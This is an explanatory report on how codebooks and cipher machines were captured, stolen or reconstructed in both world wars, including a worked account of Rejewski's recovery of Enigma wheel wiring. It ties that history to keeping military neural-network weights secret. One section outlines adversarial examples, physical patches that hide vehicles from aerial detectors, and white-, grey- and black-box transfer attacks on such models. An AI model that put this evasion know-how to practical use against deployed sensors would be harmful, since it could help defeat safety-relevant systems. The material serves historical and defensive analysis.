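# Captured cipher machines and codebooks, and what they teach about keeping military system designs secret

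## What is secret in a code, a cipher machine or a trained model?

Military cryptography puts messages into a form that only the intended receiver can read. Armed forces came to depend on it when they began sending orders by telegraph, and far more when they began using radio, because anyone in range with a receiver can copy a radio message without the sender knowing. To read the messages they copied, enemies seized codebooks and cipher machines in battle, bought or photographed them in secret, and used mathematics to work out the internal design of machines they had never seen. Cipher designers gradually learned from these losses to assume that the enemy has the design, and to make security depend on a small key that the users can change. Armed forces now put trained neural networks into sensors and weapons, and an enemy can capture or copy those too. The owner of a network, like the owner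 of a cipher machine, has to know which part must stay secret and how quickly it can be replaced if it is lost.

### Codebooks and ciphers

A codebook is a printed list that replaces words and phrases with groups of letters or digits. Sender and receiver hold identical copies. The US Department of the Army's training manual *Basic Cryptography* (1950) describes two layouts. In a one-part code, the phrases and their groups are both listed in order, so that ABABD stands for "a" and ABACF for "abaft", and a codebreaker who has solved one group can guess at the meanings of its neighbours. In a two-part code, the compilers assign the groups at random and print a second list for decoding, which takes nearly four times the labour. In both layouts, the book is most of the secret. Crypto Museum's *Codebooks* notes that an enemy who has captured or reconstructed it can read the messages.

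A cipher transforms single letters or digits according to a key. Users can lay a cipher over a code, so that a stolen codebook alone is not enough to read the message. The usual method for groups of digits was to add digits from a separate key book or table.

German submarines in the Second World War combined codebooks, key tables and a cipher machine to send a single message. *Kurzsignale on German U-boats*, on the website Cipher Machines and Cryptology, works through a convoy report under the rules of 1944. The operator uses a codebook to turn "convoy of 16 to 20 steamships" into 0516, and the position into 4545 and 8152. He takes a key number, 0384, from a table and adds it to each group digit by digit without carrying, which gives 0890, 4829 and 8436. He uses a second book to convert these into the letter groups ZLDP, OYAK and WIKW, and finds LQX, which stands for the submarine's name,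 in a call-sign list. He then types the letters into an Enigma cipher machine. In all, he uses seven books, tables and key sheets for a message that takes about 20 seconds to send.

### The naval Enigma

The Enigma was a portable electrical machine with a keyboard and a panel of 26 lamps. Pressing a key sent current through complex wiring to one of the lamps, which showed the cipher letter. *R.I.P. 401* (1944), a US Navy study of German ciphers published by Crypto Cellar Research, gives the fullest description of the naval model among this report's sources. The study is dated October 1944 but includes German key sheets for June 1945.

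The current first passed through the plugboard, a panel where ten cables swapped ten pairs of letters and left the other six unchanged. It then passed through three moving rotors, or wheels. Each was a disc with 26 contacts on each face and fixed wires inside that joined one face to the other in a scrambled order. From about the beginning of 1942, a fourth wheel sat behind them and did not move during a message. The reflector then sent the current back through all the wheels and the plugboard by a different path. A receiver with an identically set machine typed the cipher letters and read the original text off the lamps.

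The right-hand wheel moved one step with every keystroke, so typing the same letter twice usually lit different lamps. The wheel next to it moved once every 26 letters, or every 13 with some wheels, and the third moved much less often.

Every ship on a radio network set its machine from the same monthly pair of key sheets. The officer's part, the "inner setting", specified the reflector, the fourth wheel, which three of the eight ordinary wheels to use and in what order, and the position of the lettered ring on each wheel. As Kahn explains in *Keying the German Navy's Enigma*, only officers could make these changes, and enlisted radiomen then plugged in the cables and turned the wheels to the day's basic position.

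That left one thing the sheets could not settle. If every message of the day had started from the same wheel position, a codebreaker could have stacked them up and compared them letter by letter. So each message needed its own starting position, and the sender had to convey it to the receiver without showing it to the enemy. German air force operators chose their own, and Kahn reports that they fell back on keyboard runs such as QWE and on girlfriends' names. The navy made its operators pick from a book. Erskine, in *The Kenngruppenbuch Indicator System Used with the Main Wartime Naval Enigma Ciphers*, gives an example for the three-wheel machine:

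1. From the columns of the indicator book that an allotment list reserves for his network, the operator picks a group of three letters, HYU, and from any column a second group, VFN.
2. He pads them with a random letter each, to XHYU and VFNK, and writes one above the other.
3. He reads off the vertical pairs XV, HF, YN and UK and replaces each with another pair from that day's bigram table, a printed list of substitutes for two-letter pairs. The result, BMOG PYUD, travels openly with the message.
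4. He sets his wheels to the day's basic position and types VFN. The lamps show SPL, and SPL is where he starts the message.

An enemy who held the indicator book and the bigram tables could work back from BMOG PYUD to VFN, but he still needed the day's settings to get from VFN to SPL.

### How long each secret lasted

*Basic Cryptography* separates the system from the key. The system is everything that stays the same from day to day, including the rules, the machine and the wiring of its wheels. The key is the part that the correspondents choose and change. Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from 1883, holds that a military cipher system must not require secrecy and may fall into enemy hands without harm, so its security must depend entirely on the key. In practice, the naval Enigma did not divide neatly into system and key. Its secrets had a range of lifetimes, which the US Navy's analysts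 recorded item by item.

| Secret | How long it stayed the same |
|---|---|
| Wiring of the wheels | The whole war |
| Indicator book | At least as long as the United States was at war with Germany |
| Set of bigram tables | Between four and seventeen months |
| Choice of reflector and fourth wheel | Usually a month |
| Order of the three moving wheels, ring positions | Usually two days |
| Plugboard and basic position | Usually a day |
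| Starting position | One message |

The secrets that were harder to replace stayed in use longer. An operator could change a plugboard setting by moving some cables. The German navy could change a bigram table only by printing a new set and getting it to every submarine at sea before the old one expired. Changing the wheel wiring would have required new wheels for every machine. Codebooks could last for years for the same reason, in Britain as well as Germany. When war broke out in September 1939, two of the Royal Navy's three main high-grade codebooks had been in force since 1934, according to the Admiralty's *Review of the Security of Naval Codes and Cyphers*.

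The German navy guarded the wheels, the longest-lived part of its cipher machine, most closely. A naval manual, translated on the website Codes and Ciphers, grades the machine without its wheels as "Secret" and the wheels one step higher. But according to the same manual, army wheels had the same wiring as the naval wheels with the same numbers. A loss by the army therefore also exposed part of the navy's machine.

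### Counting the settings

How much protection did the key give against an enemy who already had the wirings? The US Navy's analysts answered by multiplying the choices together:

- 230,230 ways to choose the six letters that stay unplugged;
- 654,729,075 ways to join the other twenty in pairs;
- 336 ways to pick three wheels out of eight and put them in order (8 × 7 × 6);
- 4 combinations of two reflectors and two fourth wheels;
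- 26 positions of the fourth wheel;
- 17,576 positions of the three moving wheels (26 × 26 × 26).

The product is about 9.3 × 10²². Cryptographers would express this as 76 bits, since doubling the number one 76 times gives roughly that figure. The surviving scan has 624,729,075 for the paired letters, but this must be a misprint, because the printed total fits only 654,729,075. Calculating the pairings directly gives the same number, since the first letter has 19 possible partners, the next free letter 17, the next 15, and so on down to one. A. Ray Miller, a computer scientist at the US National Security Agency, reached the same result for the plugboard, 150,738,274,937,250 possible settings. Miller also counts the ring positions, which the wartime analysts left out. These multiply the full product by up to 676 and would bring it to about 86 bits.

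A machine testing a billion settings a second would need close to three million years to run through the smaller figure, which counts only the settings left to search after the enemy had learned the wiring. Miller calculates that if a codebreaker had to allow for every conceivable wheel and reflector, the four-wheel machine would have about 2 × 10¹⁴⁵ configurations. Nearly all of that number came from parts that the Germans never rewired, so it could protect them only until the first loss.

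Even the 76 bits are a poor measure of safety. A simple substitution cipher, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with a fixed other letter or symbol, has 26 × 25 × 24 × … × 1 possible keys. That is about 4 × 10²⁶, over four thousand times as many as the naval Enigma on the wartime count. *Basic Cryptography* nonetheless lists ciphers of this kind among those that codebreakers solve rapidly. Codebreakers don't need to try the keys, because the most common symbol in the message usually stands for the most common letter in the language, and they can work out the other letters from there.

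The number of possible keys measures only the work of an enemy who tries every key. Most of the Enigma's 76 bits came from the plugboard. *The Enigma*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Mainz, states that the plugboard does not affect the cycles of the wheels. If A becomes F, F becomes T, and T becomes A at some wheel position, those three letters form a cycle. The plugboard changes which letters are in the cycle but never its length. A codebreaker who can observe the lengths can therefore search for the wheel setting alone and work out the plugboard afterwards. That search has 336 × 4 × 26 × 17,576 cases, or about 614 million, instead of 9.3 × 10²². Observing the cycles was the hard part, and it took particular mistakes in how the Germans used the machine.

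The people who made up the keys gave away more. German clerks repeated wheel orders less often than chance would have, which the US Navy estimated cut the Allied work in half. All of a day's messages also shared one basic position. According to Erskine, this and differences in when the wheels turned over let the codebreakers at Bletchley Park, the British centre, reduce the wheel orders they had to test from 336 to as few as 18. Operators also kept sending stock phrases, which supplied cribs, or stretches of plaintext that a codebreaker can guess. *R.I.P. 401* concludes that the machine would have been unbreakable but for Allied skill, its own natural weaknesses and German blunders. That seems to overrate the machine, given how much the plugboard contributed to its number of possible settings.

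### Capture, theft and reconstruction

An enemy can learn any of these secrets by capture, theft or reconstruction. Capture means seizing the thing in war, from a boarded ship or an overrun headquarters. Theft means taking or buying it covertly. Reconstruction means deducing it from the system's output, which for a cipher is the intercepted traffic. Allied codebreakers reconstructed the wiring of the navy's new fourth wheel and reflector before anyone had captured a copy.

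The routes differ in what the owner can notice. After a capture, a ship or a headquarters is missing, but the owner may trust that the crew destroyed the papers in time. Crypto Museum's *Bigram tables* shows that the U-boat service printed its codebooks in red ink that ran at the slightest touch of water. A thief can copy a codebook and put it back, and the American manual warned that rapid photography could copy several hundred pages in a few minutes. Reconstruction happens entirely on the enemy's side, so nothing goes missing.

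The longer a lost item remains valid, the more the enemy gains from it. A key sheet for June becomes useless for reading new traffic in July, or sooner if the owner suspects the loss and changes the keys, which cryptographers call rekeying. A cipher machine's wheel stays useful until the owner replaces every wheel like it.

### Trained models

The modern counterpart considered here is the perception model, a trained neural network that detects, classifies or tracks objects in sensor data, including in a weapon's targeting system. Its design, or architecture, specifies how the network combines numbers. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which RAND, an American research organisation, defines as all the learnable parameters that come out of training. Engineers do not write the weights by hand, and the weights stay fixed in the field until someone updates the model.

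An enemy who wants to defeat such a model tries to make it produce a mistake, rather than to read a message. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to cause such a mistake. The alteration can be physical as well as digital. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) describes an attacker who places printed patterns on or around a vehicle so that an aerial detector fails to find it.

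Researchers classify attackers by how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker has its architecture and weights, and can calculate which change to the input will do the most damage. A black-box attacker has only what he can learn by observing the model or by feeding it inputs and noting the outputs. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) places the grey-box attacker between the two, since he may know the architecture but not the weights. An attacker without the weights can train a substitute model on similar data, build adversarial examples against it, and hope that they also fool the target. The tendency of such examples to work on a second model is called transfer. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) adds that "black-box" overstates the attacker's ignorance, since anyone who attacks an image classifier knows at least that it takes in pixels and roughly what kind of pictures it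 was trained on.

Researchers disagree about whether a real enemy ever gets white-box access. *Divided We Fall* (2025), a paper on defending image classifiers, treats it as out of reach for real-world adversaries and useful mainly for testing. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) argues that full access to the exact weights is a realistic assumption for Magika, the model it attacks. For a model carried into battle inside a sensor or a missile, the closest long record of what enemies manage to obtain is the history of codebooks and cipher machines.

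## How were codebooks captured and stolen?

The German navy entered the First World War in August 1914 with three principal codes, and by early December the British Admiralty had a copy of each. In *Room 40*, a history of the Admiralty's codebreakers, Beesly (1982) attributes this mostly to luck. Australian officers took one book from a merchant ship, Russian sailors took another from a wrecked cruiser, and a British fishing boat dragged up the last in its net.

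### Three German codebooks in four months

The captain of the German steamer Hobart did not know that war had broken out when he left Fremantle, in Western Australia, on 4 August. According to Anzac Portal's *Seizing and decoding the secret HVB codebook*, an Australian government account, coastal radio stations jammed signals day and night so that no other German ship could warn him. When the Hobart arrived off Melbourne on 11 August, Captain Richardson of the Royal Australian Navy boarded her with men disguised as quarantine officials. Customs officers searched the ship twice and found nothing. Richardson had left the crew some freedom, hoping that someone would reveal where the secret papers were by trying to destroy them.

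Someone tried to get at the hidden papers before dawn. According to Beesly, the ship's captain crept from his bunk to a secret panel with Richardson behind him. According to Anzac Portal, Richardson was in the captain's bunk, pretending to be asleep, when two crewmen came in and opened a panel under the desk. In both accounts, Richardson drew a revolver and got the papers.

They included the *Handelsverkehrsbuch*, or HVB, which German warships used to communicate with merchant ships. It replaced words with four-letter groups, such as SCZR for *König* (king). Patrol boats and minesweepers in German home waters also used it, as did submarines and Zeppelins, which made it far more useful to capture than a merchant code. Officials in Melbourne took four weeks to tell London about the find, and the copy they sent by steamer did not arrive until the end of October.

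Meanwhile Frederick Wheatley, a naval instructor in Melbourne, worked on the codebook and its cipher key. Anzac Portal suggests his work may have helped the Royal Navy destroy Admiral von Spee's squadron off the Falkland Islands that December. It's hard to tell how much the codebook contributed, because the Australians had also found sailing instructions on the Hobart that mentioned Chile and had heard that German crews were buying maps of South America.

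By the time the HVB reached London, the Admiralty already had a more secret codebook, the *Signalbuch der Kaiserlichen Marine* (SKM). On 26 August the German cruiser Magdeburg had run aground in fog on Odensholm, an island off the coast of present-day Estonia. Her crew prepared to blow her up, but someone lit the fuses too early, leaving four and a half minutes to get the men and papers off. A HistoryNet article describes what happened to four copies of the SKM. The radio officer had already burned one. A radioman threw the bridge copy into the sea, and another jumped overboard with the radio room's copy, which disappeared. The last copy lay forgotten in a locker in the captain's cabin until a Russian officer broke the locker open.

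Sources disagree about how many copies the Germans lost. Beesly lists three on board, numbered 145, 151 and 974. The two counts would match if his three were the ones that did not burn, though he doesn't say so. He also writes that the Russians offered Britain "one of the code-books", which suggests they had several, but in the HistoryNet account they found one, copied it and gave the original away. Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, later wrote that the Russians had taken the book from the arms of a drowned sailor. But the copy that Britain received, number 151, has no water damage, which is much more consistent with its being found in the locker.

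Russia offered the book if the British would send a ship for it. HMS Theseus reached a port near Murmansk on 7 September and waited more than three weeks, partly because the Russians were still copying the book and partly because the allies misunderstood each other. Two Russian officers handed copy 151 to Churchill on 13 October, seven weeks after the wreck.

Four days later, British warships sank four old German destroyers off the Dutch island of Texel. Before his ship went down, the senior German officer followed the correct procedure and threw his secret papers overboard in a lead-lined chest. On 30 November a British trawler fishing in the same waters dragged up the chest, and by 3 December the codebreakers had it. It contained the *Verkehrsbuch*, or VB, a book of five-digit groups that Berlin used with naval attachés abroad and that admirals sometimes used at sea. The lead sank the book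 but did not destroy it. The soluble red ink that the U-boat service used in the next war would have dissolved in the seawater.

### From having the book to reading the messages

Britain had no codebreaking organisation when the war began. On 5 August 1914 a British ship started cutting Germany's overseas telegraph cables, which forced Germany to send messages by radio, and the Admiralty soon accumulated intercepts. The director of naval intelligence passed them to Sir Alfred Ewing, the director of naval education, who recruited German teachers from the naval colleges. None of them knew anything about codes. The Secret Service supplied what it believed to be a copy of a German codebook, but it was worthless. In November the group moved into Room 40 of the Admiralty's Old Building, which gave the group its name.

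When the SKM arrived, Ewing's staff could read the weather reports and almost nothing else. The Germans had also enciphered most of their coded messages, replacing each letter of a code group with another letter. The book gave OAX for *Oktober*, for example, but the operator might send JVM.

Fleet Paymaster Rotter, the intelligence division's expert on Germany, recovered the substitution within a week. He worked on a series of numbered messages from the German navy's transmitter at Norddeich. The Germans had enciphered the serial numbers along with the text, and serial numbers make excellent cribs because the next one is easy to guess. A codebreaker with the SKM could look up the group for the expected number and compare it with the group in the intercept. If OAX had been enciphered as JVM, then J stood for O, V for A and M for X in every other message sent with that key.

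Even then, the British were intercepting Norddeich's broadcasts about Allied shipping, which contained nothing about the German fleet. Russell Clarke, a barrister and radio amateur who had volunteered his services, saw some of these intercepts in Ewing's office and told Ewing he could pick up hundreds of fleet messages a day on shorter wavelengths. Ewing had a single aerial at Clarke's station, on the Norfolk coast, and was reluctant to take it off German army traffic. He agreed to try it for a weekend, and the results persuaded him to start a round-the-clock watch on the German navy.

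On 14 December, Room 40 read a message showing that German battle cruisers would sail early the next morning. The British sent ships to catch them on their way home, but the Germans shelled Hartlepool and Scarborough and escaped in the mist. 1914-1918-online's *Room 40* calls this the codebreakers' first failure because they did not detect the raid. The HistoryNet article says the codebreakers did give warning, but the admirals wrongly concluded that the main German fleet would stay in port. Its version is more convincing because it describes the message and the Admiralty's discussion in detail. On 23 January 1915, Room 40 read an order for a sortie to the Dogger Bank, in the North Sea. A British force was waiting the next day and sank the cruiser Blücher, five months after the Magdeburg ran aground.

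### Why codebooks are so hard to replace

According to a codebreaking manual released by the NSA, a code is highly secure unless the enemy captures the book or collects enough messages to solve it. Navies struggle to prevent either. Every ship needs the entire book to send and read messages, so an enemy has to capture only one ship. The Germans had issued the HVB codebook to every warship with a radio, to coastal stations and to the head offices of 18 steamship companies, which passed copies on to their own ships. An unarmed cargo steamer near Melbourne therefore carried the same book as the minesweepers off the German coast. Kerckhoffs had objected to codebooks on such grounds in 1883.

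Ships that have not yet received a replacement codebook can't read messages in the new code, so headquarters must either wait or keep using the old book for some traffic. The size of the SKM made replacing it harder. It was six inches thick and had 34,304 groups, including one for "ram enemy flagship" but none for "aeroplane". Beesly thinks that 5,000 or 10,000 groups would have been plenty, and the navy could have replaced a book of that size much more easily. German naval headquarters produced a new book in the summer of 1916, but the fleet refused to use it because it was too cumbersome.

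The SKM stayed in force until May 1917, more than two and a half years after the Russians had found it. Naval headquarters dismissed warnings that the Russians might have it. Bird and Hines, in *In the Shadow of Ultra*, a study of German naval intelligence, cite Kahn's description of the navy's delay as "one of the greatest security failures in history". In November 1914 the Germans radioed the governor of German South West Africa that the enemy had the HVB and its key, yet they kept using the book until early 1916. Within months, the British got a copy of its successor from a Zeppelin. The Germans probably never thought about the chest off Texel again, and most users of the VB kept it until the end of the war.

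The Germans changed the key to the second encipherment from time to time, but this could restore only the protection that encipherment added, because Room 40 still had the codebook. Beesly reports that the SKM's keys were not difficult to solve.

### The burglary in Rome

In the Second World War, Allied boarding parties seized papers for the naval Enigma, but armies and navies also lost codebooks to covert theft. In September 1941, while the United States was still neutral, General Cesare Amè, the head of Italian military intelligence, approved a break-in at the American embassy in Rome. Wil Deac writes on HistoryNet that Amè had keys to every embassy in the city except the Russian one. Two policemen and two Italian employees of the embassy went in at night, and one of the employees, a messenger named Loris Gherardi, opened the military attaché's safe.

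In the American embassy, the Italians found the Black Code, a codebook named after the colour of its binding, and the tables for its second encipherment. American military attachés and ambassadors used the code all over the world. The Italians photographed everything and put it back, so the embassy had no missing book to report.

The most valuable messages in this code came from Colonel Bonner Fellers, the American military attaché in Cairo. Because the British wanted American support, they let him visit the front, talk to their officers and read their documents, and he radioed long reports to Washington. *The Lost Keys to El Alamein*, by the German cryptanalyst Flicke, gives the timetable for one report. Cairo transmitted it at about 8 a.m., a codebreaker in Berlin had it at 9 and deciphered it by 10, and General Rommel, the German commander in North Africa, received it at 11:30. Another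 report, dated 11 June 1942, said that British raiders would attack nine Axis airfields over the next two nights. According to Deac, the raiders succeeded only where the defenders had not been warned, or had ignored or mishandled the warning.

It is unclear how much the burglary helped the Germans. Deac writes that the Italians gave them only edited versions of the messages, and that German codebreakers solved the code on their own. The CIA's editor, in a note to Flicke's account, writes that after the theft German and Italian cryptanalysts had only the second encipherment left to work out. Flicke dates the first German success to early July 1941, two months before the break-in. If he is right, the Germans began by reconstructing the code themselves, and the stolen book can at most have helped them finish.

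Flicke is less reliable on what the messages achieved. He credits them with most of Rommel's victories, but the CIA's editor warns that he habitually exaggerates. According to the editor, the Germans failed to take Egypt mainly because their high command would not give Rommel enough tanks and guns.

By Deac's count, Rommel had Fellers's reports for six months and 11 days, until 29 June 1942. The Americans did not know that their code was compromised, but the British had begun to suspect a leak. British security officers asked Fellers about his precautions, were apparently satisfied, and looked elsewhere. Flicke blames a German radio play for ending the supply of reports. The play, broadcast two days before the messages stopped, showed an American attaché in Cairo gathering information and sending it to Washington. In another version, which the CIA's editor also doubts in part, captured German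 signals officers revealed the secret. Fellers's successor used a different cipher, which Flicke recalls the Germans could not solve. Amè thought that the Americans should have replaced their codes as soon as they entered the war, which would have limited the Axis advantage to a few weeks.

### A sunken submarine and a buried trunk

The Japanese knew almost immediately that they had lost codebooks from their submarine I-1, and they tried hard to undo the loss. *The Sinking of the Japanese Submarine I-1 off of Guadalcanal* (Bradsher, 2017) describes how the books were lost. Allied codebreakers had read messages about submarines bringing supplies to Kamimbo Bay, on Guadalcanal, and two small New Zealand warships were waiting when I-1 arrived on 29 January 1943. One rammed the submarine three times, and it ran onto a reef 300 yards from a beach that Japanese troops still held. The survivors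 took the current codebooks ashore and burned or buried them, but left behind old codebooks and reserve codes meant for the coming months.

Four nights later, the submarine's surviving senior officer went back with depth charges, but the explosion was too weak to destroy the wreck. On 10 February eight dive-bombers, escorted by 42 fighters, attacked it and hit it once. Another submarine, I-2, failed to find the wreck in the dark on 13 February, and American patrol boats drove her off two nights later. By then American divers were bringing up codebooks. On 17 February two of them saw a torpedo pass nearby as they were returning to the surface. Intelligence staff on Guadalcanal dried the books on top of a warm radio receiver and sent them to the codebreakers at Pearl Harbor. Admiral Halsey, the American commander in the South Pacific, took the Japanese attacks as a sign that the wreck might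 also contain a cipher machine.

According to Pacific Wrecks, Japanese naval intelligence concluded that the enemy had probably compromised I-1's codes. The navy then made changes that were giving American codebreakers extra work by mid-April. The captured reserve codes could help the Americans read new messages only if the Japanese still used them, so they may have been worth little. The other material from the wreck stayed useful longer, and American translators published crew diaries, lists of signals staff and technical papers from it until January 1944.

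That same month, the Japanese army lost a code library without realising it. Its 20th Division was retreating from Sio, on the coast of New Guinea, across mountains and flooded rivers, and the radio platoon could not carry its steel trunk of codebooks. According to Stewart, a US Army historian, the men could not burn the books because of heavy rain and the risk that Allied aircraft would see the smoke. They tore off the covers to show their superiors as proof that the books had been destroyed, and buried the trunk beside a stream. Australian engineers searching for mines found it on 19 January 1944.

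The pages went to Central Bureau, the Allied codebreaking centre in Brisbane, where the staff dried them in kitchen ovens and on clotheslines. Central Bureau had already solved some Japanese codes but was struggling with the army's main one. With the library it was soon decrypting about 2,000 messages a day. It also sent a copy to the US Army's codebreakers in Virginia, who decrypted another 36,000 in March alone. General MacArthur used the results to speed up his landings along the New Guinea coast. Abraham Sinkov, Central Bureau's American assistant director, believed his staff would eventually have solved the code without the trunk, which saved them time and labour.

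The Japanese had false physical evidence that the books had been destroyed. The Center for Cryptologic History's *History Today* (2014) reports that Central Bureau was still reading Japanese army messages of 28 May and 20 June, which revealed the plan for a July attack. It does not connect these messages with the Sio trunk, so we can say only that the find probably remained useful for at least five months.

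| Item | Route | Delay after the loss | Period of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| HVB, from the Hobart | Capture, by boarding in disguise | About 11 weeks to reach London | Until early 1916 |
| SKM, from the Magdeburg | Capture by Russia, which shared it | Seven weeks to reach London, about ten until the British could read messages | Until May 1917 |
| VB, from the chest off Texel | Chance recovery by a trawler | Nearly seven weeks to reach Room 40 | Until 1917 for admirals, the end of the war for most others |
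| Black Code | Theft, by photographing the book and returning it | Disputed; Rommel had the reports by December 1941 | Until 29 June 1942 |
| Codebooks from I-1 | Capture, by divers | Two weeks until divers recovered the first books | Unclear; the Japanese had changed their main code by April 1943 |
| Army code library from Sio | Capture of a buried trunk | Probably a few weeks | Probably at least until June 1944 |

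## How could codebreakers reconstruct a machine they had never seen?

The German army began sending Enigma messages by radio in July 1928. By early 1933 a Polish mathematician, Marian Rejewski, had worked out how the wires ran inside the machine's wheels, although he had never seen an army Enigma. He calculated the wiring from intercepted messages. He also needed some papers about the machine that a German official had sold, but they did not show the wiring.

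The Cipher Bureau, the codebreaking office of the Polish general staff, knew the commercial Enigma. As Rejewski recalls in *How Polish Mathematicians Deciphered the Enigma*, a parcel reached the Warsaw customs house around the end of 1927, and a German firm's representative asked for it back so insistently that the customs officers grew suspicious. The Bureau's staff opened it, studied the cipher machine inside and packed it up again. The Bureau later bought one. The army's model had different wheel wiring and a plugboard, and the Poles' first attempt to break it failed. Some popular histories say that the Poles had an army machine as well, but the mathematician Cipher Deavours rejects this in a comment printed with Rejewski's article.

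The Bureau then ran a course in codebreaking for mathematics students who knew German, and in September 1932 it hired three of them: Rejewski, Henryk Zygalski and Jerzy Różycki. That autumn it gave Rejewski the commercial machine and dozens of army messages a day. He could not find the wiring by trial and error, because there are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to wire a single wheel.

### A starting position sent twice

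The army Enigma of 1932 had three wheels, which could go in any of six orders, and a plugboard with six cables. Each message needed its own starting position. The operator chose three letters for it, typed them twice with the machine set to the day's basic position, and sent the six resulting letters at the head of the message. He typed them twice because radio reception was often poor. In an example from a German manual of 1930, described on the website CryptoCellar, the basic position is FOL and the operator chooses ABL. He types ABLABL and sends PKPJXI.

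An eavesdropper who picks up PKPJXI knows that P and J, the first and fourth letters, stand for the same letter. Rejewski (1980), in *An Application of the Theory of Permutations in Breaking the Enigma Cipher*, explains what follows from this. Suppose the first letter of a message is D and the fourth is V. The operator pressed some unknown key, say X, and lamp D lit up. Three letters later he pressed X again, and lamp V lit up. The Enigma is reversible, so pressing D at the first position would have lit lamp X. The codebreaker therefore knows, without knowing what X was, that enciphering D at the first position and then the result at the fourth gives V.

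Every operator used the same basic position that day, so Rejewski could combine their messages. If three of them begin DMQ VBN, VON PUY and PUC FMQ, the first and fourth letters link D to V, V to P and P to F. With enough messages, the chain eventually returns to D and closes into a cycle. Rejewski gives the number needed as about 60 in one paper and about 80 in the other. These are the cycles for the day he uses as his example:

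| Letters compared | Cycles |
|---|---|
| First and fourth | (A) (S) (BC) (RW) (DVPFKXGZYO) (EIJMUNQLHT) |
| Second and fifth | (D) (K) (AXT) (CGY) (BLFQVEOUM) (HJPSWIZRN) |
| Third and sixth | (ABVIKTJGFCQNY) (DUZREHLXWPSMO) |

### Why the plugboard cannot change the cycle lengths

In each row, the cycles come in pairs of equal length. Casselman (2009) shows why in *Marian Rejewski and the First Break into Enigma*, using an alphabet of eight letters. At any one position, an Enigma swaps letters in pairs. Say the first position swaps A with H, B with C, D with E and F with G, and the fourth swaps A with D, B with F, C with E and G with H. Then A becomes H at the first position, and H becomes G at the fourth. Repeating both swaps from G gives B, then E, then A again, so the cycle is A G B E. Starting from H gives the other cycle, H D C F. The second cycle contains the first-position partners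 of the letters in the first, in reverse order, so the two must be equally long.

A plugboard cable between A and C swaps those letters on the way in and on the way out. With the cable added, the first position swaps C with H and A with B, the fourth swaps C with D and A with E, and the other pairs stay the same. The cycles become C G B E and H D A F. A and C have changed places, but both cycles still have four letters. More cables would rename more letters without changing the cycle lengths.

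According to Rejewski, the Germans had added the plugboard because the three wheels had only 105,456 combinations of order and position, which seemed too few. Six cables multiplied that number by about 100 billion but did not change the cycle lengths. So once the Poles knew the wiring, they could build a card index of the cycle lengths for all 105,456 combinations, which took them over a year. With the index, they could look up the day's cycles and find most of the key in 10 to 15 minutes.

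### From cycles to single encipherments

Each cycle describes two encipherments, one after the other, but Rejewski needed all six separately. He knew that the machine swaps each letter with one in the other cycle of the same length, and that the neighbours of two swapped letters are swapped too. He could therefore write one cycle above the other, with the second reversed, and read off the swaps as vertical pairs, but he did not know how far to slide the lower row. The example day has 20 possible alignments for the first and fourth letters, 27 for the second and fifth, and 13 for the third and sixth, which makes 7,020 combinations.

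He settled the matter by guessing that some operators were lazy enough to choose AAA. A and S each form a cycle of one letter in the top row of the table, so the encipherment of AAA must begin with S. Three different openings that day began with S. In two of them, the second letter was U or J, which belong to nine-letter cycles, while A belongs to a three-letter cycle and so cannot be their partner. The third, SYX SCW, passed every test. *The Polish recovery of the Enigma Rotor wiring*, a paper signed F.L.C. that works through the whole calculation, adds that SYX SCW occurred five times that day. If it stood for AAA, then the machine swapped A with X at the third position, which fixes the alignment:

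```
ABVIKTJGFCQNY
XLHERZUDOMSPW
```

So the third position also swapped B with L, V with H, and so on. Rejewski found BBB and KKK among the other openings in the same way, which fixed the remaining alignments. The Germans later banned starting positions with three identical letters. Operators then avoided repeating any letter, and Rejewski found he could use this habit too.

He concluded that the Germans would have done better to send the starting position unenciphered. Enciphering it had failed to hide it and had given him six successive encipherments from the same machine.

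### Four unknowns

Call these encipherments E₁ to E₆. Rejewski wanted to know what wiring would produce them. On about four days in five, only the right-hand wheel moved during the first six letters. He could therefore treat the other two wheels and the reflector as a single fixed part, Q. For each *k* from 1 to 6, this gave him the equation

Eₖ = S H Pᵏ N P⁻ᵏ Q Pᵏ N⁻¹ P⁻ᵏ H⁻¹ S⁻¹

Read from left to right, the formula follows the path of the current. S is the plugboard, H is the entry wiring that leads from the plugboard to the wheels, and N is the right-hand wheel. After passing through Q, the current goes back through the same parts in the opposite direction, as the ⁻¹ indicates. P moves each letter to the next one in the alphabet, and the powers of P on either side of N account for the *k* steps the wheel has turned.

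Rejewski had six equations for four unknowns: S, H, N and Q. In 1980 he still did not know whether anyone could solve them without further data.

### What Schmidt sold

In 1931, French intelligence recruited Hans-Thilo Schmidt, an employee of the German army's cipher office, for a good salary (Foucrier, 2023). On 8 November he handed over copies of two manuals, one on operating the Enigma and one on setting its keys, and he later supplied tables of daily keys. Captain Gustave Bertrand, the French officer in charge, passed the material to Warsaw. In December 1932 Rejewski received the keys for September and October of that year.

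The papers described how operators used the machine and listed the plugboard connections, wheel order and other settings for each day of two months. They did not include the wiring of the wheels or the reflector, and Rejewski had to guess the entry wiring. The French had no success with the papers. When Polish, French and British codebreakers met near Warsaw in July 1939, Rejewski found that neither the French nor the British had got past the first difficulties.

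The key manual also contained a 90-letter message about a column of enemy infantry, along with its encipherment and the key, which made it an excellent crib. Manuals normally use invented examples, but CryptoCellar reports that this one is genuine and deciphers perfectly on a machine with the army's three wheels and its original reflector. Rejewski remembered that it had saved him some work when he was fixing the last details of the wheels. *Enigma: the spoils of Gustave Bertrand* (Bouchaudy, 2020), a study of the surviving French papers, concludes that the Poles seem not to have used it. Rejewski was writing almost half a century later and may have been mistaken, but even by his account the message helped only at the end.

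### Solving for the wheel

The key tables gave Rejewski S, so he could remove the plugboard from his equations. For H, he assumed that the army had kept the wiring of the commercial Enigma, which connected the keys to the wheels in the order of the German keyboard, QWERTZU. The equations then produced contradictions. He suspected that the middle wheel had moved, so he tried messages from other days, but he failed every time. The Bureau considered giving up. Rejewski wrote that buying the commercial machine had greatly impeded the work it was supposed to make easier.

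In December 1932, or perhaps early in 1933, Rejewski guessed that the German army had connected the keys in alphabetical order. The guess worked at the first attempt. He believed the British had been stuck at the same point. At the 1939 meeting, the British codebreaker Dillwyn Knox asked first about the entry wiring, and Knox's niece later wrote that he was furious at how simple it was.

With S and H known, Rejewski could strip both from each equation, undo the outer shifts and get

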